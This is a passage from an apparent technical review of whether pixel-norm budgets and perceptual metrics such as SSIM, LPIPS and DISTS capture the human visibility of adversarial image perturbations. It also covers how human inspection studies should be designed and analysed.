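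To find which measure came closest, Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the corresponding size of the original image and looked for the measure whose values varied least across participants and directions. The 3-norm did best, though its values still varied considerably. Like every other norm, it is wrong about the cat's eyes by a factor of about 1.7. The ranking is less certain than the refutation, since a different set of ten directions could have favoured another p. Vila-Tomás and colleagues note that vision researchers still disagree about which exponent to use when they combine the responses of a model of vision.

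Unequal thresholds don't by themselves show that small changes are visible. Somebody could set the budget below the threshold of the most visible direction and accept that this rules out many larger changes that would also go unnoticed. But some of the thresholds in this study are low. For the fast gradient sign method on the panda, the L1 median was about 4 levels per value, half of the 8-level budget that some attack papers use. For PGD on the macaw, the root-mean-square change at the median was about 2 levels.

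The experiment's limits affect these absolute figures more than the comparisons. Participants used their own computers or tablets, so the screens and probably the viewing distances varied. This variation can't explain the difference between the dots and the eyes, because the same 42 people judged both. But everyone saw the trials in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected some directions more than others. The experiment also used only three photographs, which is enough to refute a rule meant to hold for all photographs but not to establish a new one.

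The participants also knew to expect a change and could look back at the original at any time. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* notes that people in natural conditions typically can't compare the same image with and without a target. The thresholds therefore relate to whether people can tell an altered image from its original, not whether they would suspect that it had been altered.

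### Distortions of equal Euclidean length

A forced-choice experiment supports the case against L2 and avoids the problem of cautious observers. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) used computer models of vision to find the distortions people should notice most and least easily.

Let f(x) be the list of responses that a model gives to image x. The matrix

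J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

describes how far those responses move when the image changes slightly. Its eigenvectors are particular directions of change, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the square of how far the responses move per unit of Euclidean length. If people responded as the model does, their threshold in that direction would be proportional to 1/√λ. A direction with an eigenvalue of 100 would need only a tenth as much distortion as one with an eigenvalue of 1.

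For six photographs, the researchers computed the directions with the largest and smallest eigenvalues and measured how much of each distortion observers needed to detect it. Observers saw the original and the distorted photograph for one second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. Each threshold was the amount of distortion at which observers chose correctly 75% of the time, estimated from 120 trials. Ten observers judged distortions derived from VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, and 19 judged distortions from models fitted to people's ratings of image quality.

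The baseline in this experiment was Euclidean (L2) distance, which predicts the same threshold in every direction. Observers' thresholds instead differed between the directions identified using the better models, most of all for models with local gain control, the mechanism that also helped to predict masking. One of these models imitated an early stage of human vision and had just 12 adjustable parameters. It separated visible from hard-to-see distortions much better than a general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters, although the network's predictions had correlated slightly better with people's quality ratings on test images (0.86 against 0.82). Both were trained on the same ratings. The experiment used only six photographs, and the distortions came from models of vision rather than from attacks on a classifier. Still, it shows that L2 misses differences in visibility even when a calibrated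 screen and forced choices remove much of the uncertainty in Sen and colleagues' method.

### Equal distances that change the label

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether changes within a budget can be not only visible but also large enough to alter what people think a picture shows. They recruited 399 people for three experiments, one for each common norm. Separate groups labelled unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, and images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. If the groups disagree about the label, the change must be visible, but agreement doesn't establish that it is invisible, because images that look different can still get the same label.

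For L0, the researchers used 75 MNIST digits. An automatic attack changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third group, a member of the team edited the digits by hand with feedback from the network, and changed 4.5%, or about 35 of the 784 pixels. For the other norms they took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs per experiment and ran two versions of an attack at the same fixed budget. One version kept SSIM high and the other pushed it down. People then gave the correct label this often:

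| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4.9% or 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the hand-edited digits were nearly always wrong and still rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5. In the L-infinity experiment, even the attack that was supposed to be inconspicuous significantly lowered people's accuracy.

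These budgets are large. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, about three times the common budget of 8. An L2 distance of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of nearly 28 levels, about 35 times the average distortion of Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended network. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 because they found no established upper limit for imperceptible L2 changes. They acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower budgets, but add that many attacks might then fail too. The results show what these budgets permit, and Sharif and colleagues stress that published adversarial images may well be imperceptible, since an attack within a generous budget need not make the most visible change available.

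Sen and colleagues object that this design is insensitive, because people notice a change in a normal-sized photograph well before it makes them change its label. That makes the result stronger where people did change their labels, but the 97% accuracy on attacked digits is weak evidence about whether anyone could see the alteration.

Unaltered images can also be close together. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows two MNIST digits from different classes with an L2 distance of only 3.21. He found that a digit could be closer to one from another class than to a noisy copy of itself, whether distance was measured by L0, L1 or L2.

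The norms also fail by assigning large distances to changes that people barely notice. In two examples from Sharif and colleagues, slightly rotating and shifting 32-by-32 photographs made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The pictures look much the same to people, but in each at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the largest single change was at least 87% of the full range. That L2 distance is more than twice the limit at which people mislabelled 43% of the images altered to fool them.

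### The defence of norms as a lower bar

Researchers who accept all of this can still have good reasons to use norms. Goodfellow says they are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (2022) argues that a defence which performs badly against norm-limited attacks is much more likely to fail in real use. On this view, a norm is used to set a minimum standard for a classifier, not to measure what people see.

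The argument works for claims that a classifier is fragile. If changing each pixel value by 2 levels makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, the network has made a mistake whether or not faint grain is visible in the picture. The original label only has to remain correct for the altered image. A proof that no change within a given L2 distance alters a network's output also remains valid, because it depends only on the network and the distance.

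But passing the minimum standard does not show that a classifier is robust in general. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity attacks remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations. The standard can also be too high. At the perturbation budgets in Sharif and colleagues' experiments, some altered images no longer look like their original class, and a classifier trained to keep the old label on them would learn to label them differently than people do.

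The defence does not support claims that an attack is invisible because its norm is small, or stealthier than another because its norm is smaller. Those claims need evidence about what viewers can see. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers use human studies as well as computed similarity scores until better measures exist.

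## How perceptual metrics work and where they fail

A perceptual metric is a computed score meant to match how different two images look to people. If such a metric did this much better than pixel norms, it could repair the second premise, because researchers could argue that a change with a small perceptual distance is invisible, even though a change with a small pixel distance may not be.

Four metrics show the main approaches. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness in two images, CIEDE2000 compares their colours, and LPIPS and DISTS compare a neural network's responses to them.

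### SSIM

Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli published the structural similarity index, or SSIM, in 2004. It compares two images one small window at a time. For each window, the program computes the mean brightness μ and the variance σ² in both images, and the covariance σ₁₂, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + A)(2σ₁₂ + B) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + A)(σ₁² + σ₂² + B))

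For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual constants are A = 6.5 and B = 58.5, which keep the result stable in dark or flat windows. Identical windows score 1. The image's score is the average over all windows.

Here are four alterations of a tiny window of four pixels:

| Original | Altered | L2 distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 102, 98, 102, 98 | 4 | 0.936 |
| 80, 80, 120, 120 | 82, 78, 122, 118 | 4 | 0.995 |
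| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 102, 102, 102, 102 | 4 | 0.9998 |
| 80, 120, 80, 120 | 120, 80, 120, 80 | 80 | −0.86 |

The top two rows add the same grain, but it lowers SSIM much more in the flat window. When the mean brightness stays the same, the formula simplifies to

1 − SSIM = variance of the perturbation / (σ₁² + σ₂² + B)

So SSIM is close to squared error divided by the local variation. The division roughly accounts for contrast masking, much as Guo and colleagues' score does.

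In the last row, moving fine stripes sideways by one pixel turns every light pixel dark and every dark pixel light, so SSIM falls below zero even though a viewer might not notice the shift. Averaging, by contrast, can make the score too high. If 1% of the windows score 0 and the rest score 1, the image scores 0.99, but an inspector may look straight at the damaged 1%. The formula also has no term for viewing distance or screen brightness.

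### CIEDE2000

Researchers usually compute SSIM on brightness alone, so it can miss a change of colour. CIEDE2000 is an international standard for the difference between two colours. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (how vivid it is) and its hue H, and combines the differences:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/a)² + (ΔC/b)² + (ΔH/c)² + r × (ΔC/b) × (ΔH/c)]

The divisors a, b and c depend on the colours, because people are more sensitive to some differences than to others. For chroma, b = 1 + 0.045 × the average chroma of the pair. For two vivid colours with an average chroma of 40, b is 2.8, so a chroma difference of 2.8 counts as 1. For two near-greys, b is close to 1, so a difference of about 1 counts as 1. The term with r is a correction that mainly affects blues.

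CIEDE2000 suits large, even patches of colour. To apply it to a photograph, researchers typically compute the colour difference, ΔE, at every pixel and then average or add up the values. The result does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so fine and coarse stripes of the same two colours get the same score, although people see the coarse ones more easily. CIEDE2000 also gives a large difference for a wall recoloured from white to green, even if the new picture looks natural.

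### LPIPS and DISTS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares the effects of two images on a network trained to classify photographs, often an early one called AlexNet. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers called activations at each position. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, give the formula for the version with learned weights. The calculation has five steps:

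1. Run both images through the network and record the activations in several layers.
2. Divide the list at each position by its Euclidean length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's lists from the other's.
4. Multiply each difference by a learned weight.
5. Square the results and add them up at each position, average over the positions in a layer, and add the layers together.

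Suppose the activations at one position are 3 and 4 for the original and 4 and 3 for the altered image. Dividing each pair by its length, 5, gives 0.6 and 0.8 for the original and 0.8 and 0.6 for the altered image, so the differences are 0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying these by weights of 1 and 0.5 gives 0.2 and −0.1, and their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. If the altered image had produced 6 and 8 instead, the differences would be zero, because step 2 removes changes in overall strength.

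The LPIPS weights are trained on BAPPS, a dataset of human similarity judgments. People saw an original image patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. Training uses a small extra network to predict each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and adjusts the LPIPS weights to bring the predictions closer to the real choices.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root of the total. Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. Even ignoring the difference in weights, a distance of 0.5 with the square root is 0.25 without it.

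Deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS) applies a comparison like SSIM's to network activations. For each type of activation, it compares the two images' texture using their average activations and their structure using the covariance between their activations, both computed over the whole image. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) attributes DISTS's tolerance of small distortions to these global measures and to a blurring step inside the network.

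That tolerance makes the metric less useful as evidence that a change is invisible. If an attacker replaced a patch of gravel with different gravel, the average activations might barely change, so the texture part of the score would stay good, but people switching back and forth between the two pictures would see the stones shift.

### The human judgements behind the scores

| Metric | Score for identical images | Human judgements used to fit or check it |
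|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 1 | Quality ratings of compressed photographs |
| CIEDE2000 | 0 | Small differences between even patches of colour |
| LPIPS | 0 | Choices of which distorted patch is closer to an original |
| DISTS | 0 | Quality ratings of distorted photographs |

Apart from the colour data, these judgements mostly concern distortions that people can easily see, such as a blurred patch compared with a discoloured one. A metric may predict these judgements well and still be wrong about the smallest blur the same people would notice. Berardino and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between predicting quality ratings and predicting visibility.

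Ghildyal and Liu report how well several metrics agree with the human choices in BAPPS. Over 36,344 cases, LPIPS with AlexNet scored 69.8% and DISTS 68.9%, compared with 63.2% for L2 and 63.1% for SSIM. In the 12,227 cases where all participants chose the same patch, LPIPS matched their choice in 92.4%, DISTS in 91.3%, SSIM in 80.8% and L2 in 79.7%. The network-based metrics are clearly better at this task, while SSIM barely differs from L2.

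### A test on adversarial images

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial images. Participants recruited online saw a photograph and an altered version of it for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether the two images were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

The researchers compared seven attacks at three bounds each. Two attacks limited the pixel norms, one altered the image through its JPEG representation, one called StAdv moved pixels slightly, and one called ReColorAdv changed the colours. The other two, PPGD and LPA, were new attacks that searched for errors within a limit on LPIPS. Participants called this share of the altered pairs different:

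| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 levels) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (600, 1,200 and 2,400) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate. The L-infinity attack at 2 levels was therefore only slightly more noticeable than no change. At 8 levels, a budget that many papers treat as invisible, people noticed a difference in more than a third of pairs. They might have noticed more with the images side by side and no time limit. But every attack targeted a classifier trained to resist it, and attacks on ordinary classifiers may be less visible.

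The researchers then compared the average LPIPS distance for each group of images with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network with random weights. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the visibility of different kinds of attack much better than L2 can.

But a correlation between group averages doesn't show that LPIPS is accurate for individual images. Testing each attack at three bounds also raises the correlation for any metric, since a larger bound tends to increase both the distance and the visibility of the change. The agreement was also far from exact, as people called 27% of the LPA pairs different but only 9% of the PPGD pairs at the same LPIPS limit of 0.5. Part of this gap could be because PPGD didn't use all of the distance it was allowed.

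### Scores come without a visibility threshold

Even if a metric ranked images perfectly by how visible their changes are, the ranking alone wouldn't show at what point people stop noticing the changes. Laidlaw and colleagues define a threshold below which people cannot tell two images apart, and note that it may vary from image to image. Their study doesn't find a single LPIPS value that serves as this threshold.

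Ghazanfari and colleagues nevertheless cite the study to claim that people can see the difference between images whose LPIPS distance exceeds 0.5. But with an LPIPS limit of 1, participants still called 55% of the LPA pairs and 75% of the PPGD pairs the same. With a limit of 0.25, they called LPA pairs different more than three times as often as identical pairs. The share of pairs called different rises gradually with the limit, so any cutoff depends on how many noticed changes a researcher will accept.

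Laidlaw and colleagues also use "imperceptible" loosely. They write that LPA reduced their most robust ImageNet classifier to 2.4% accuracy while remaining imperceptible, but that figure comes from the medium bound, where people called 27% of the pairs different.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *RAID*, a collection of 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. At budgets of 8, 16 and 32 levels, the mean LPIPS distance from the unattacked images was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40, and the mean SSIM was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. Eddoubi and colleagues say that a lower LPIPS supports a claim of lower measured distortion, but not a claim that people cannot see the change, so they don't call their perturbations imperceptible, even at 8 levels. The standard deviation of LPIPS at 8 levels was 0.07, almost as large as the mean, so some images probably had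 much larger distances than the average.

### Metrics disagree

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, report nine indices because they consider no single metric of imperceptibility perfect. Six compare an altered image with its original, two score the altered image alone, and one compares whole sets of images. The researchers attacked 1,000 photographs using a budget of 16 levels. Some of their results for four existing attacks are as follows:

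| Measure | PGD | MI-FGSM | GRA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 32.0% | 42.9% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM at several scales (higher is better) | 0.953 | 0.923 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.155 | 0.289 | 0.262 | 0.293 |
| DISTS (lower is better) | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| NIQE, a naturalness score (lower is better) | 8.29 | 13.08 | 7.88 | 6.75 |

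GRA distorts the images less than MI-FGSM according to LPIPS, but more according to DISTS and MS-SSIM. MI-FGSM scores better on six of the nine indices and GRA on the other three. OPS has the best NIQE score of the seven existing attacks in the study but the worst DISTS score, and Dai and colleagues point to visible artifacts in its images. A researcher who reported only one index could make almost any of these attacks look relatively inconspicuous.

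These indices disagree partly because they measure different things. NIQE doesn't use the original and estimates how natural an image looks, while LPIPS estimates how similar the image looks to its original. But LPIPS and DISTS both use a neural network to compare an image with its original, and they still rank GRA and MI-FGSM differently.

SSIM and LPIPS also disagree in comparisons across papers. RAID's images at 8 levels had a lower mean SSIM than those from Demchenko and colleagues' attack on compressed representations, which suggests more distortion, but also a lower mean LPIPS, which suggests less. Differences in image size or in the LPIPS network may explain some of the disagreement, and they are another reason not to apply a cutoff from one paper to another.

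Attack success also affects these comparisons. PGD looks least distorted at 16 levels by most indices, but it succeeded only 32% of the time. Dai and colleagues reduced the budgets of stronger attacks until they succeeded only as often as PGD, and those attacks then scored better than PGD. They also introduced a penalty on the largest pixel change. The largest change usually stayed at 16 levels, but LPIPS improved by an average of 17%. They suggest that the penalty leaves fewer values at the limit. They acknowledge that none of their indices matches human perception perfectly and name tests on people as the next step.

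*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) examined whether attack success is related to distortion, testing seven attacks on medical images with seven networks, four datasets and five budgets. For vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, attack success had almost no correlation with SSIM (0.05), PSNR (−0.03) or L2 (0.01). The distortion measures were strongly correlated with each other (−0.96 between SSIM and L2).

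Larger perturbations may still help attackers. Attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 84.5% of the time on average in every dataset, which left little variation for distortion to explain. Curl and colleagues also used networks trained on ordinary photographs, without further training on medical images. They defined success as the share of images misclassified after the attack, so it might include errors that would have happened without one. It is safer to conclude that a success rate can't replace evidence about how visible the perturbations are.

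### Small changes can fool the metrics

LPIPS and DISTS rely on neural networks, so an attacker can try to fool both the metric and the classifier. Ghildyal and Liu tested this using the 12,227 BAPPS cases in which people had unanimously chosen one distorted patch as closer to the original. They altered the chosen patch slightly until the metric rated the other patch as closer. The new rating is wrong if people would still choose the same patch.

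PGD could change each value by up to about 4 levels, the fast gradient sign method by up to about 6, and a third attack could change only one pixel. The table shows how often each attack reversed a choice that the metric had originally got right:

| Metric | PGD | Fast gradient sign method | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 39% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 70% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 64% | 82% |
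| LPIPS with VGG | 88% | 77% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 27% | 67% |

LPIPS with AlexNet was the most accurate of these metrics before the attacks, but changing a single pixel reversed 82% of its correct choices. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, so one pixel was a larger part of the picture than it would be in a normal photograph. In a test on another dataset, enlarging the images from 64 to 256 pixels per side reduced PGD's success rate from 85% to 73% against LPIPS and from 12% to 4% against DISTS.

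Ghildyal and Liu relied on small average pixel errors, typically 1 to 3 levels, and on their own inspection, rather than asking people to judge the altered patches again. A small pixel error is weak evidence that a change is invisible, but the original votes were unanimous, so a change of a few levels probably wouldn't reverse many of them.

These attacks mainly made a metric exaggerate a difference. The opposite error, a low distance for a change that people can see, would undermine evidence that a change is invisible. Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in reverse, making the worse patch score as closer to the original, so metrics can err in both directions.

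### Why tuning an attack to a metric weakens the evidence

Some attacks cap or minimise an image's score on a perceptual metric. Citing the low score as evidence that the change is invisible is then circular, because the attack searched for images with low scores. An image can score low because people can't see the change or because the metric underestimates how visible it is.

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate perturbations that are all equally visible, and an accurate metric would score each one at 10. The actual metric's scores have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 1,000 scores will be about 6.8 on average. Choosing that candidate cuts the reported distance by almost a third without making the change any harder to see. An attacker who follows the metric's gradient can search far more effectively than this.

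The scores in RAID don't have this problem, because its attacks limited the largest pixel change and did not optimise LPIPS or SSIM. Dai and colleagues' penalty doesn't use a perceptual metric either, but they chose its strength separately for each attack, which could bring back a mild form of selection.

Checking the result with a second metric helps, but metrics can share errors. Ghildyal and Liu shifted pixels slightly to make 2,726 patches that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet. These patches reversed only 6% of the correct choices made by each of DISTS and LPIPS with VGG. After 20 further steps of PGD against AlexNet, the figures rose to 33% for DISTS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG, compared with 26% for SSIM and 12% for L2. A test on people is therefore better evidence than a second metric. Laidlaw and colleagues ran such a test on their own attacks and found that two attacks with the same LPIPS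 limit differed in visibility.

### Metrics built to resist attack

One response is to make the metric harder to fool. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained R-LPIPS on the BAPPS choices while an attacker altered one of the two distorted patches at each step. Training changed only the weights that LPIPS applies to AlexNet's activations, not AlexNet's own weights.

The gains from R-LPIPS were modest. On patches distorted by neural networks, an attack of up to 8 levels on one patch reduced agreement with people from 83.5% to 70.0% for ordinary LPIPS and from 83.0% to 75.2% for R-LPIPS. On recoloured patches, the same attack left R-LPIPS at 58.0%, slightly below ordinary LPIPS at 58.7%. Without an attack, R-LPIPS also did worse on traditional distortions, at 70.9% against 74.6%.

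Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value that would produce a large LPIPS distance. For nearly all the images, LPIPS exceeded 0.5 while R-LPIPS stayed very low. They count the high LPIPS scores as errors because they consider such changes nearly imperceptible. But the scores may have been partly right. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is almost 13 levels on the 0–255 scale, and Laidlaw's participants often noticed changes of 8 levels.

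Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to limit attacks on classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist LPIPS-limited attacks. One classifier's accuracy fell from 26.6% under PPGD to 4.3% under the R-LPIPS version. Both attacks had a limit of 0.5, but R-LPIPS scores some perturbations much lower than LPIPS does, so the same limit may allow a larger change. Ghazanfari and colleagues say the changes are invisible and show examples, but they report no test with viewers.

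A metric can also resist attacks built against another metric and still be vulnerable to direct attack. Ghildyal and Liu's strongest attack on ordinary LPIPS reversed only 13% of the correct choices made by ST-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS designed to tolerate small shifts. When they attacked ST-LPIPS directly on another dataset, they reversed 82% of its correct choices on small images and 48% on larger ones.

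Making a metric more resistant to attack would make its errors harder to exploit, but it wouldn't establish the score at which a distortion becomes visible. R-LPIPS learns from the same human choices as LPIPS. People chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original, so their choices don't show whether anyone could see a difference.

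## How to test whether altered images pass human inspection

Perceptual metrics don't come with a score below which people stop noticing a change, so a claim that an altered image passes human inspection needs a test on people. The premise that an invisible change passes inspection hardly needs such a test, but some attack papers make the stronger claim that their images look natural despite large changes. Whether a study supports that claim depends on what participants see, what they know beforehand and how the researchers count their answers.

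### Which question each design answers

The most direct test of visibility puts the altered image next to its original. In the *IAP* study, participants saw 20 such pairs and could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both looked clean, or that both looked adversarial. Guessing would give a 50% detection rate if participants had to choose a side, so the 4.2% rate for IAP mostly means that they chose one of the other two answers. Even someone with a faint suspicion could answer that both looked clean. The wrong answers would show whether participants who chose a side were guessing, in which case they would have picked the clean image as often as the altered one. If they almost never picked the clean image, some of them could see the patch.

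*AUV-Fusion* (2025), which describes an attack on recommender systems that use product photographs, showed 50 pairs of images to 100 volunteers and treated a score close to 0.5 as a sign that people cannot tell the images apart. But people can also average 0.5 when they can tell every pair apart. If an attack made half the photographs look slightly sharper and the other half slightly worse, people might pick the original every time in one half and the altered image every time in the other. Separate results for each pair would reveal this.

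*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) used a three-choice task with photographs of faces, in which guessing gives 33%. At a budget of 8 levels, volunteers identified the altered image 60.8% of the time. If they noticed the noise in a share p of the trials and guessed in the rest, then p + (1 − p)/3 = 0.608, so p is about 0.41. Noise that people notice in two trials out of five is not imperceptible, although the paper describes this result as discrimination at a threshold level.

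In a same-or-different test, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues ran, viewers see the two images one after the other. They have to remember the first image, so they may miss changes that would be obvious side by side.

Single-image tests show each image without its original for comparison. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) used this design to check whether viewers accepted changes in lighting. Each image appeared on a 27-inch monitor for 2 seconds, and participants then had 10 seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. Of the 100 images each person judged, 25 were originals and the rest came from three attacks. The originals provide a baseline, because ordinary photographs also have artefacts. However, artefact scores don't measure whether viewers suspect tampering, and a two-second viewing shows only what people notice at a glance.

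Participants in that study had also practised on two clean images and two with obvious noise, so they knew what to look for. A warning like this changes the question as much as removing the original does:

| What participants do | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pick the altered image from a pair | Can people see any difference from the original? |
| Say whether two images shown in turn are the same | Do people notice a change when they have to remember the original? |
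| Judge one image after a warning | Can people who are looking for alterations find them? |
| Judge one image without a warning | Does the alteration make people suspicious in the first place? |
| Do any of these under a short time limit | Do people notice at a glance? |

### The conditions a real inspector works in

A guard or content moderator has no original to compare with and may go weeks without seeing an altered image. The test closest to these conditions would show one image at a time, for as long as the job normally allows, and hide a few altered images among many benign ones. Ideally, the researchers would give participants another task, such as labelling the pictures, and ask about alterations only at the end. Asking alerts participants to look for alterations, so each participant can answer only once without being warned.

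It's easier to make altered images rare. If 1 image in 100 is altered, collecting 500 answers about altered images takes 50,000 answers in total. At 6 seconds per image, that is about 83 hours of viewing, or £750 at the £9 an hour that Fazlija and colleagues paid. They estimate that testing one attack with equal numbers of real and altered images costs about £215. The more realistic test therefore costs more but is still affordable.

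Most studies warn participants and alter half the images or more, which makes the changes easier to spot than they would be in practice. An attack that fools these participants would probably also fool people who aren't looking for it, but one that fails the test might still get past a bored moderator.

### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

Participants may flag many altered images because they have a good eye or because they flag nearly everything. A measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime") separates the two:

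d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1.

The formula follows from a simple model in which each image gives the inspector some impression of oddness. Oddness has a standard deviation of 1 within each group of images, and its average is 0 for benign images and d′ for altered ones. The inspector flags any image whose oddness exceeds a cut-off c, so z(false-alarm rate) = −c and z(detection rate) = d′ − c. Subtracting the first from the second leaves d′ and removes c, which reflects only how cautious the inspector is.

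So a detection rate of 42% can mean very different things:

| Altered images flagged | Benign images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 42% | 0 |
| 42% | 10% | 1.08 |
| 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of about 0.95 corresponds to 75% correct answers in a two-alternative forced-choice test, a level often used to define the just-noticeable difference.

Without benign images, a test can't measure the false-alarm rate needed to calculate d′. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026), a paper on attacks that add cloud or haze to satellite pictures, showed 30 people one altered picture and asked whether the haze seemed artificial or fully natural. Twenty-one called it artificial. This doesn't establish that they could detect the attack, because 70% of people might also call real haze artificial if asked the same question. The result also comes from a single image, so it can't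 show how the attack performs in general.

### A study that reported both rates

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* provides both rates for its attack, M-Attack-V2, from the test in which participants judged 50 images one at a time. The results are averages over ten groups of participants:

| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images recognised as clean | False-alarm rate | d′ |
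|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 98% | 2% | 1.85 |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

The paper emphasises that 58% of the altered images passed the human check at 16 levels, but this was mainly because participants were very reluctant to flag anything. When they did flag an image, they were nearly always right. The bell-curve model estimates that they would have caught about 72% of the altered images if they had flagged more readily and accepted false alarms on 10% of clean ones. The attack is much harder to spot at 8 levels, where the same calculation gives 34%, though participants still did clearly better than chance.

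A working inspector would probably move the cut-off in the other direction, to flag fewer images. Where nearly every image is benign, even a false-alarm rate of 2% leads to many pointless investigations. If the inspector could accept only one false alarm per 1,000 benign images, a d′ of 1.85 would mean catching about 11% of the altered images, and a d′ of 0.88 just over 1%. So even at 16 levels, where the changes can be seen, M-Attack-V2 might well get past a real inspector most of the time, because altered images are rare and the inspector has to limit false alarms.

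The d′ of 1.85 is imprecise because, when false alarms are this rare, a small error in their rate has a large effect on z. The share of clean images recognised at 16 levels had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across groups. Moving the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points in either direction gives a d′ from about 1.6 to 2.4.

The paper also compares four attacks at 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 they thought were most perturbed. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were perturbed, but all of them were. Participants selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2. These shares have to average 50% because each participant had to select half the images, so they can rank the attacks but not show how visible any of them is. If the researchers had replaced AnyAttack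 with a subtler attack, the other three shares would have risen even though the images from those attacks were the same.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two groups were the same. An unsurprising result doesn't show that they are the same, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real difference. If such a result counted as proof that an attack is invisible, a visible attack would be more likely to pass when fewer people were tested.

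In one condition of the three-choice test in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, volunteers were right 35% of the time, which the paper wrongly calls "statistically identical to random chance". The number of answers determines which higher rates this result can rule out. With 100 independent answers, for instance, the true rate could be as high as 44%, which would mean that people notice the change in about one trial in six and guess in the rest.

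The same problem arises when nobody notices anything. Suppose 50 people each judge one altered image and none of them flags it. If the true detection rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p = 5.8%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is therefore still compatible with a detection rate of nearly 6%. An attacker who submits 1,000 images could then expect inspectors to flag up to 58 of them. To bring the limit below 1%, a study would need about 300 answers with no detections. The answers also need to be independent, so 50 answers from five people, or from 50 people looking at the same picture, provide less evidence than answers from 50 people who each judge a different picture.

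An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tries to show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One has to reject the possibility that the difference is below the margin's lower limit, and the other that it is above the upper limit. The researcher can call the groups equivalent only if both tests succeed.

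The three invented studies below compare the average ratings of real and altered images, with a margin of 0.2 points in either direction. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. In a large study, each one-sided test passes only if the estimated difference is at least 1.645 standard errors inside that test's end of the margin.

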